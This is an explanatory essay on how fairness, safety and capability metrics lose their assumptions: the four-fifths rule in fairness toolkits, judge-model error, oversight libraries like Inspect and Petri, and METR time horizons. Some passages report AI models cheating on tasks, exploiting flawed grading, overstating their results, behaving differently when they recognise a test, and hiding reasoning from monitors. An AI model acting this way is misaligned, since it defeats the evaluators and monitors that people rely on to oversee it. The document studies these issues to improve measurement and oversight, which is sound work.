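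Lenders can at least check how the new scores would have performed. *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data* (Nunes, 2026) describes historical scores for both models, covering roughly 2013 to 2025, that the two companies published for testing. But lenders made almost all of the loans in the data using the classic score, so the data can't show what happens once they can choose which score to use.

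## Metrics built into software libraries

A software library is a collection of ready-made functions, which are pieces of code that take inputs and return a result. Many fairness and safety metrics now come in this form. A programmer who wants to know whether a hiring model favours men, or how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, can install a free library, write a few lines of code and get a number. Often nobody reads that number, because it goes straight into another program that approves or blocks the model.

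Suppose a library has a function called "disparate impact", which compares how often an employer hires people from two groups. The programmer gives it a list of applicants, with each applicant's group and the employer's decision, and it returns 0.6. "Disparate impact" is a term from American discrimination law, so most people will assume that the function tests for a breach of that law. The library's developers have also chosen default settings, such as which group is the baseline and what to do about applicants who didn't state their group, and these apply unless the programmer changes them. The result doesn't show the sample size. The documentation may explain all of this, but programmers can use the function without reading it.

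Unlike a hospital alert or a bank's daily VaR figure, an open-source library lets anyone read exactly how it computes the result, and it does the arithmetic the same way every time. The formula therefore tends to remain unchanged when it is packaged. But the code can't determine whether the data and the decision are of the kind the formula was designed for.

### From a rule of thumb to a function

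American regulators often use the four-fifths rule to screen hiring practices such as credit checks. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage.

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official reason for choosing 80%, but one account from the time describes two compromises. The drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff could not carry one out. They also disagreed about the threshold, with one camp favouring 70% and the other 90%. Under their final scheme, an employer who passed the 80% test would not face a significance test.

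Federal agencies put the rule into their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, had up to 80,000 investigations a year to sort through at the time. The agencies explained that the rule of thumb was "not intended as a legal definition" and was meant to keep their attention on serious gaps.

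A court requires much more than a ratio to find disparate impact. The plaintiff must establish the first four points below, and the employer can then defend itself on the others.

| Legal question | What the function does |
|---|---|
| Does the law protect this group? | Accepts any two groups |
| What is the right comparison population? | Uses whoever is in the data |
| Which statistical test suits the facts? | Runs no test |
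| Did the employer's policy cause the gap? | Nothing |
| Is the policy a business necessity? | Nothing |
| Would a less discriminatory alternative work? | Nothing |
| Has the employer carried out workable fixes? | Nothing |

The choice of comparison population alone can decide a discrimination case. An analyst judging whether a fire department discriminates against women in staffing Brooklyn could compare its Brooklyn firefighters with the people of Brooklyn or with the people of all of New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

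The metric also differs from the rule it came from. Many computer scientists use a definition from a paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which compares a minority with the majority group instead of the group with the highest rate. Suppose an employer hires 40% of applicants from the majority, 60% from one minority and 36% from another. The second minority's rate is 0.9 times the majority's, which passes under this definition, but it is only 0.6 times the highest rate, well below the regulators' threshold. The result also depends on which outcome the programmer counts. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approvals is 0.92, which passes even though the bank turns down the second group five times as often.

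### Two misleading results

The ratio can mislead even in hiring because it ignores sample size. Suppose an employer hires 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men. The ratio is 0.6, which fails the rule. But if women and men had equal chances, a gap at least this large would occur about 65% of the time. Hiring one more woman would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8. That would pass under the guidelines, which set the threshold at less than four-fifths, but it would still count as disparate impact under Feldman's definition, which includes 0.8 itself.

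Now suppose a much larger employer hires 4,500 of 10,000 women and 5,500 of 10,000 men. The ratio of the hiring rates is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the gap of 10 percentage points is about 14 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Watkins and Chen report that courts give more weight to significance tests than to the rule, and that one federal court found that technically satisfying the rule was not a sufficient defence.

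Significance tests have the opposite weakness. With 100,000 applicants in each group, hiring rates of 49.5% and 50.5% differ by more than four standard errors, though few people would call the gap serious. An analyst needs both the ratio, which measures the size of a gap, and a significance test, which measures how hard the gap is to attribute to chance. A function that returned the two rates and the number of applicants in each group would let users calculate either.

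Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, agree that the rule flags some practices that don't deserve further scrutiny and misses others that do. They see additional problems when developers use such a test as a target while building a model. For example, a vendor whose screening tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women could reach a ratio of 0.8 by passing ten more women at random. If the employer then rejects all ten at interview, the tool will have passed the test without any more women being hired.

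### What the toolkits call it

Watkins and Chen surveyed fairness toolkits, which are libraries for measuring how a model treats different groups. The four open-source toolkits are listed below with their downloads as of February 2022.

| Toolkit | Downloads | Name for the ratio | Suggests an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | 392,000 | Selection rate ratio | No |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 179,000 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
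| Aequitas | 84,000 | Impact parity | Yes |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 21,000 | 4/5 test | Yes |

Some toolkits extended the rule further. Aequitas applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including the false positive rate, which is the share of people the model flags among those it should not flag. A model with false positive rates of 1% for one group and 1.5% for another would fail, while one with rates of 40% and 48% would pass. Audit-AI's introduction correctly described the rule as one for hiring but applied it to every field without warning that other rules may apply. Companies also sell mortgage lenders software that computes the ratio, although American fair lending regulations don't mention the four-fifths rule.

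Most users of these toolkits did not learn that the rule is only a screening test for hiring. The agencies had stated this in writing, but programmers received only the threshold. Fairlearn handled the problem best. It used a neutral name, set no threshold, and warned in its documentation about moving metrics between settings. Even so, Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and took 80% from IBM's toolkit instead. This fits Porter's view that people want a fixed rule because it spares them from defending a judgement.

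The rule may soon lose part of its official standing. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November and an effective date in January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal later went to the White House for review. The EEOC said in its summary that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. If the rescission takes effect, the code of a toolkit that describes 80% as the EEOC's requirement will run as before, but the toolkit will contain an outdated assumption in addition to the one its authors never passed on.

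### How practitioners use the toolkits

Studies of users suggest that better documentation would solve only part of the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists working with explanation tools and surveyed 197. These tools estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Many of the data scientists trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. They were trained people using software made for them, so a lack of technical skill is unlikely to explain their difficulties.

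Wesley Deng and colleagues (2022) asked industry practitioners to think aloud while using fairness toolkits, then ran a survey to see how widely the findings applied. The practitioners needed more help adapting the tools to their own situations and discussing the results with colleagues. A function that calculates a ratio of 0.76 does little to help someone decide whether that ratio matters for their product or explain it to a lawyer.

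In 2023 Agathe Balayn and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and compared how they worked with and without fairness toolkits. The toolkits had good and bad effects, and much depended on the person and the organisation. This gives some support to the people who build toolkits, since an imperfect metric can prompt a team to look at a problem it would otherwise have ignored. All three studies predate the AI coding agents that now write much of the code that calls these functions. An agent can read the documentation in seconds, but that doesn't mean it will tell the person who asked for the number about an assumption that affects the result.

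### One name for several calculations

Even the formula can differ between libraries that use the same name for a metric. In 2023 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and ran a popular ranking of them, investigated why its MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA model was far below the published one. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face ran three implementations of it on the same models.

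| Implementation | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| Evaluation Harness (EleutherAI) | 48.8% | 52.7% |

LLaMA led by more than six points under the original code and HELM, but trailed by four under EleutherAI's code. The three implementations used slightly different prompts and scored answers differently. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters A to D and took the highest as the model's answer. HELM gave credit only if the correct letter was more probable than every other continuation, including words outside the four options. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both letter and text.

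Each of these is a reasonable way to mark a multiple-choice test, not a coding error like the one TPP made with QRISK2. Hugging Face could find the cause because all the code was public, and EleutherAI later updated its version. But someone who saw only "MMLU: 48.8%" would have had no reason to suspect that the figure depended on the library.

Safety benchmarks reuse metric names just as freely, according to *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), which catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks and records how each one defines its metrics. In one benchmark, a "safety score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information. In another, it is an equally weighted average of several aspects of safety for a particular user, and in a third it is a weighted score for medical safety. A higher refusal rate is good if a benchmark contains harmful requests but bad if it contains harmless requests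 that sound harmful.

The "attack success rate" measures how often attempts to make a model misbehave succeed, and it can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, each on a different request. The success rate is 5% per attempt and 50% per request, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure as the attack success rate.

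Solanke also describes NESSiE, a benchmark that shows how much a metric's definition can affect the score on a single test. It pairs a case in which the model should withhold information with one in which it should provide it. A model that handles each kind of case correctly 80% of the time could get both right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs. A model that refuses everything scores 100% for safety but zero on the joint measure, which counts only pairs in which both responses are correct.

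The catalogue's evidence for widespread name reuse is a set of examples. Solanke acknowledges that a full count of repeated names and differing definitions would make the case stronger. The examples show that two safety scores can't be compared by name alone, but they don't show how often people make that mistake.

### What Inspect and Petri return

Oversight libraries are reusable software for testing, grading, auditing or monitoring AI models. One of the best known is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, released in 2024. In June 2026, AISI announced that it was publishing more of the software behind its evaluations. An Inspect test consists of a set of prompts, a procedure for running the model on them, and a scorer. For questions without a fixed answer, the scorer can use a judge model to grade the output.

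According to Inspect's 2025 documentation, the model under test grades its own answers by default if the programmer doesn't name a judge. That may be harmless in a quick trial of the code, but in a safety test it assumes that the model can recognise faults in its own output. A table of results doesn't show that the model graded itself unless the programmer adds that information.

By default, Inspect reports a standard error alongside the average score. The standard error covers variation between prompts. If 10% of 300 outputs break a rule, it is about 1.7 percentage points. But if the prompts amount to only 30 independent trials, for example because many are rewordings of one another, the standard error should be about 5.5 points. Inspect can make this adjustment, but the programmer has to specify which prompts belong together. No setting covers the chance that the judge is wrong or that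 the prompts don't resemble real ones.

Inspect also keeps a log of each run, including the full conversations, the settings and any explanation the judge gave. The log records the conditions behind the average, but readers won't see them if somebody copies only the average into a slide.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the work. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. An auditor model then holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools the scenario needs. A judge model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception. In its first trial, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. It acknowledged at the time that reducing a model's behaviour to numbers inevitably loses information.

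Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke misbehaviour, so the average score can't be read as a rate in ordinary use. A model that deceives the auditor in 10 of 100 scenarios doesn't necessarily deceive 10% of its users. The rate in ordinary use could also be higher than the average, because the scenarios may omit something that users do every day. Petri is better suited to finding examples of bad behaviour for people to read, which doesn't require the scenarios to be representative.

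A team that uses either library's metrics to predict how a model will behave in use has to assume that the judge is accurate, that the scenarios are representative and that the model acts the same way in tests as in use. It can check the first assumption with fairly simple arithmetic.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, so it catches 90% of outputs that break a rule and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable ones. If the true violation rate is p, the share of outputs it flags is 0.9p + 0.03(1 − p). Solving for p gives (flagged share − 0.03) / 0.87. For any judge, the formula is:

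true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

| Share of outputs the judge flags | Implied true violation rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | −1.1% (impossible) |
| 3% | 0% |
| 4% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 8.0% |
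| 30% | 31.0% |

When the judge flags 4% of outputs, the true violation rate is only about 1.1%, and roughly three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. This is the same base-rate problem as in the general practice with few sick patients. At high violation rates, missed violations outnumber false alarms, so the flagged rate is too low.

The correction also changes comparisons between models. A model with 5% of its outputs flagged looks 25% worse than one with 4%, but its true violation rate is about twice the other's. That conclusion assumes the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models. If it misses more violations in outputs written in its own style, even the ranking could be wrong.

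A true rate cannot be negative, but a negative estimate is useful as a warning. The judge should mistakenly flag about 3% of outputs even from a model that never breaks the rule. In a test of 300 outputs, that means nine flags, and chance alone would produce six or fewer about one time in five. In a test of 10,000 outputs, it means 300 flags, and 200 is far too few to be explained by chance. The judge must be wrongly flagging a smaller share of acceptable outputs than it did when its specificity was measured, perhaps because the new prompts are easier to judge. Users would miss this if the function returned only the raw 2% or rounded the negative estimate up to zero.

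When violations are rare, a small error in the judge's measured accuracy can cause a large error in the estimated violation rate. Suppose the figure of 97% came from 200 acceptable outputs, six of which the judge flagged. The real rate of false alarms could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. With 4% of outputs flagged, the true violation rate could be between zero and 3.4%. Running the judge on another 10,000 outputs would hardly narrow this range. The team would learn more by having people check several hundred additional outputs.

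### How reliable judge models are

The measured reliability of judge models depends heavily on the task. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, reviewed the evidence for safety-critical work and found consistently low reliability where judging requires specialist knowledge. In one study of answers about nuclear medicine, scores based on matching words did not correlate with radiologists' ratings, and a judge model's scores correlated only modestly.

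Results are stronger for sorting cases into categories. Clegg and colleagues cite a blinded comparison in which the best models outperformed clinicians at identifying safety problems in 240 patient dialogues. Models have also improved much since 2025, so the older accuracy figures probably understate what the best judges can do now. But a library will run with whichever judge the programmer chooses, and a cheap one may be no better than the ones in these studies.

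Omissions are particularly hard to detect. Clegg and colleagues give the example of a patient who once received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs permanently sensitive to high levels of oxygen. Anaesthetists routinely give extra oxygen, which could kill this patient. A summary of the medical record that leaves out the bleomycin may still be fluent and correct in every sentence. A judge that reads only the summary can't detect the omission, so somebody has to check the record.

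One proposal is to combine several weighted metrics and call in a human reviewer when the evaluators disagree about something critical. This is sensible, but it depends on the evaluators making different mistakes. If two evaluators each miss 10% of violations independently, only 1% of violations get past both. If they miss the same ones, perhaps because they learned from similar data, 10% get past both and their agreement looks reassuring.

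AISI's own practice shows how an evaluator can report a judge's limits. In a study of models that cheat on tests, AISI repeatedly adjusted its automated monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor might still miss some cases, AISI presented its results as lower bounds. The results are lower bounds only if false alarms are very rare. With the 97% specificity above, a flagged share of 4% would be more than three times the true rate, so it would not be a lower bound.

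### When a model recognises the test

Even a perfect judge can grade only the behaviour it sees, and models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI has stated that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether models act as their developers intend. One concern is that models behave better when they recognise a test, though recent measurements show a more mixed pattern.

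Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In each situation, a model working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was for.

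Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the test's correct purpose and telling them an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. A model told that the test measures persistence, for example, might bypass a restriction that it would follow in real use.

A small experiment on a newer model found the more familiar pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

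These results may be compatible. The added line described the test as one of behaviour, so it gave Fable 5.2 a strong hint both that it was being tested and why. The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author called the findings very tentative. On an ordinary programming task with flawed grading, Fable 5.2 did exploit the flaw, and it seemed to overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. A team that relied only on obvious traps would have concluded that the model had become far more honest.

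Since the error can go in either direction, a team can't treat test results as a worst case or a best case and has to compare them with behaviour in use. One method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, gives a new model the openings of earlier real conversations and grades what it does next. OpenAI reports that the realistic context makes models much less likely to treat the exchange as a test. The simulation represents only behaviour that is reasonably common in current use, so tests aimed at rare and serious harms are still necessary. The approach in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to expose bad behaviour.

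### A monitoring assumption that is expiring

Oversight libraries also include monitors, which check an AI agent while it works. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes as it plans. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from such evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor that reads reasoning depends on the assumption that the agent writes down the reasoning that matters.

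That assumption held fairly well for the early reasoning models, which had to work through hard problems in text, but it is becoming less true. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and can better control what their written reasoning contains when instructed to.

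The models in the second kind of test were following explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often a model would leave something out in ordinary use. Models also struggled to keep leaving things out over very long stretches of reasoning, and AISI considers monitoring useful despite the decline.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced AISI's May 2026 study of how oversight might degrade, which was based partly on 25 expert interviews. Just over six months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties oversight relies on were weakening faster than AISI had expected. The makers of monitoring tools have therefore had a clear public warning, but a team that installed a monitor before May and has had no reason to look at it since may have missed it.

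The expired assumption can make a safety metric appear to improve. Suppose a team found in the spring that its monitor caught 90% of rule-breaking runs and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. The agent broke a rule in 5% of runs, so the monitor flagged about 7.4% of all runs. In the autumn the team switches to a new model that breaks rules just as often but writes down less of its reasoning, and the monitor now catches only 60% of violations. The flagged share falls by a fifth, to about 5.9%, and the team's dashboard shows this as an improvement.

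Correcting for judge error with the spring figures would make the estimate worse, turning 5.9% into 3.3% when the true violation rate is still 5%. To get the right answer, the team has to measure the monitor again on the new model, using runs in which people already know whether the agent broke a rule. Those runs are harder to collect for a model whose reasoning is harder to read.

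## Benchmark scores and AI evaluation dashboards

Programmers get numbers from oversight libraries, but most other people see AI test results on an evaluation dashboard, a display that summarises them as a few scores, ranks or colours. The tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers run on different models to compare them.

One of the most influential benchmark scores is the time horizon, from the non-profit research group METR. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes technology optimists, people worried about AI safety and chief executives drawing large conclusions from METR's chart of this score. METR has explained the chart's assumptions more fully than most makers of scores do, so readers can compare what METR wrote with what people took away.

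### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's suite has 228 tasks in software and AI research, which take people from a second to about 30 hours. METR timed skilled professionals on the tasks and averaged the times of their successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

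METR fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is a slope that controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, then:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting the chance to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table shows two invented models.

| Task length | Model A (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | Model B (h = 9 hours, β = 0.93) |
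|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 80% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

Model A has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours and Model B about 2 hours. A chart of 50% horizons would rank A above B, although B does better on every task shorter than about five hours.

In March 2026 Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR, replaced the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on every task under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The model's 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better scores, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks, where METR has little data to correct it.

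The curve is a convenience and doesn't describe how models solve problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles and compared its curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two curves produced similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

### What readers took the chart to mean

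In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, published a list of the time horizon's limitations on METR's website. The list starts with a misreading of the term. The horizon measures how much human work an AI model can replace, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can run unsupervised for 12 hours.

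A manager can't safely hand a model every task shorter than its time horizon. Kwa notes that some work isn't worth automating until the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

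The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's figures come mostly from software and research tasks. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of tasks, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to read a computer screen.

Public accounts have dropped these conditions in different ways. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as getting twice as good roughly every seven months, which treats a doubling of task length as a doubling of ability. Gary Marcus complained about social media posts that extended a finding about software to tasks in general, though he acknowledges in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's paper made no such claim. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg labels a chart of METR's data with the 50% success rate and warns that it doesn't cover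 every real job, but then describes the tasks as work that AI can complete "reliably".

Readers have also erred by underestimating AI agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a colleague of METR's evaluation team, describes agents writing a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' time horizons would suggest. These jobs had very precise specifications, so an average over METR's tasks was a poor guide to performance on them.

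MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and one of the study's authors predicted in its article that the caveats would get lost in the publicity whatever METR did. Most readers saw only a screenshot or a headline, without these assumptions. Poleg's page is an exception, because it includes the caveat within a few lines of the misreading.

### How far one horizon can move

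METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) narrowed the intervals by enlarging the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But models soon neared the limit of what the new suite could measure too, and their estimated horizons became sensitive to how METR analysed the data.

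Part of the sensitivity came from a mistake. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a regularization term, a penalty that in this case made every fitted curve shallower than it should have been. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The other variations that Barry tried were choices on which careful analysts could differ. Different curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. For Opus 4.6, the choice of tasks mattered even more:

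| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths, all tasks | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min |

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the AI research tasks that account for almost all of the difference. The model seems to be especially good at that kind of problem. If so, both figures are legitimate, and a handful of tasks changes the result by nearly five hours.

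The adjustment for task lengths is less certain. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to include many whose length METR overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Barry warns against relying on the exact results.

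Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem among shorter tasks. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated this relationship from the results of 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both tenfold increases look the same size on METR's chart. Their two alternative methods predicted held-out results better than a refined version of METR's on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction makes little difference to the strongest models.

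They also found that repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. A 50% horizon is therefore closer to solving half the tasks of that length than to solving any task of that length half the time. Someone who reruns a failed task will succeed less often than the second reading implies.

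### Why the trend is sturdier than its points

These corrections leave METR's main finding intact. Kwa argues that the important result was the long-run growth rate, one doubling every six to seven months, rather than any model's exact horizon. If every horizon were ten times too long, the line would move down without changing its slope. At seven months per doubling, a milestone such as a one-month horizon would arrive about two years later. The gap between the highest and lowest figures for Opus 4.6 equals about eight months of growth at that rate. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, and a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that many other curves also produce it.

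The evidence that growth has sped up is weaker. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures but cautions that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in those fields because answers are easy to check automatically.

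Forecasts are even weaker. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four statistical models to METR's data. The models fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

Some commentators have extended the chart by converting other scores into estimated horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published on their models' performance in the companies' own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Work inside a company is messier than METR's tasks and comes from a different population, so the gap isn't evidence that METR mismeasured its own tasks. But a manager who used the converted figures to plan company work would greatly overestimate the length of the tasks the models could complete.

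METR changed its tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a second MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks show some of the old chart's limits in the results, where readers are more likely to see them than in a separate list.

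### Test setup, consistency and expiry

Other benchmark scores lose different conditions, such as the test setup (the instructions, tools and software around the model). Suppose a developer publishes a score of 95% on a reasoning test, achieved with tools and instructions adapted to its model, which scores 70% on the test's standard setup. A rival publishes its own model's score of 80% on the standard setup. A table of each developer's best published score will rank the first model higher, although the rival's model did better under equal conditions. The effect isn't always large. METR changed its evaluation infrastructure when it enlarged its task suite, and it attributed only a relatively small share of the changes in time horizons to the new infrastructure.

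The better setup depends on the purpose. A company that will build its own software around a model may care more about the adapted score, because it shows what the model can do with suitable support. Someone comparing models under equal conditions needs the standard score. If a table has a single unlabelled column of scores, neither reader can tell which kind it reports.

Scores also tend to omit how consistently a model succeeds. Suppose a model gets 97% of a set of easy questions right on a single try. If it has an independent 97% chance on each attempt, it will get the same question right five times in a row only 86% of the time. But if repeated attempts at a question tend to give the same result, as they do on METR's tasks, the model may answer most questions correctly every time and a few wrongly every time.

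A model can score 97% on single tries by failing about 3% of the time on every question, or by failing every time on about 3% of the questions. The difference matters when thousands of people ask a product the same question every day. In the first case, about 3% of the people who ask any given question get a wrong answer, while in the second, everyone who asks one of the questions the model always fails gets a wrong answer.

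A benchmark score can become misleading when an assumption behind it stops being true. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software, and it was once one of the main measures of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The assumption that the problems were new to the models had been true of earlier models, whereas the faulty tests had been wrong from the beginning. Old leaderboards don't reflect such an announcement unless someone edits them.

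### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. A benchmark with a fixed setup, fresh questions and narrow error bars can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a "safety" test that counts refusals has poor construct validity if a model can refuse every request in the test but still help with the same harmful project when the user spreads it over ten messages.

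Nguyen and Fithian ask five questions about scores like the time horizon. Are the tasks representative of the real work? Can one number for difficulty and one for ability explain the results? Does human time mean the same thing from task to task? Does human time predict whether a model will succeed? Does an equal step along the scale represent an equal improvement? They studied the last two and assumed favourable answers to the rest. Human time predicts success well overall on METR's tasks, but not always elsewhere. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's success.

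Critics of METR have focused on whether its tasks are representative. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says the tasks are contrived, though it credits METR with being open about this. It also says the group of professionals who set the human times was small and biased. These professionals were new to the code they worked on. An employee who knows a codebase well may be much faster, so the "human time" on the chart is the time of a skilled outsider.

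Two reviews suggest that weak construct validity is common. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The experts recorded how each paper defined the property to be measured, chose its tasks and analysed its scores. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Around half were designed to measure abstract properties, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that lacked a clear or settled definition.

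In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) classified 210 safety benchmarks by the kinds of risk they test, how they turn results into a measure of risk, and how they connect that measure to the world.

| Finding | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Test only known risks with predetermined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
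| State which risks they leave uncovered | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Justify those levels on stated principles | 14 | 7% |

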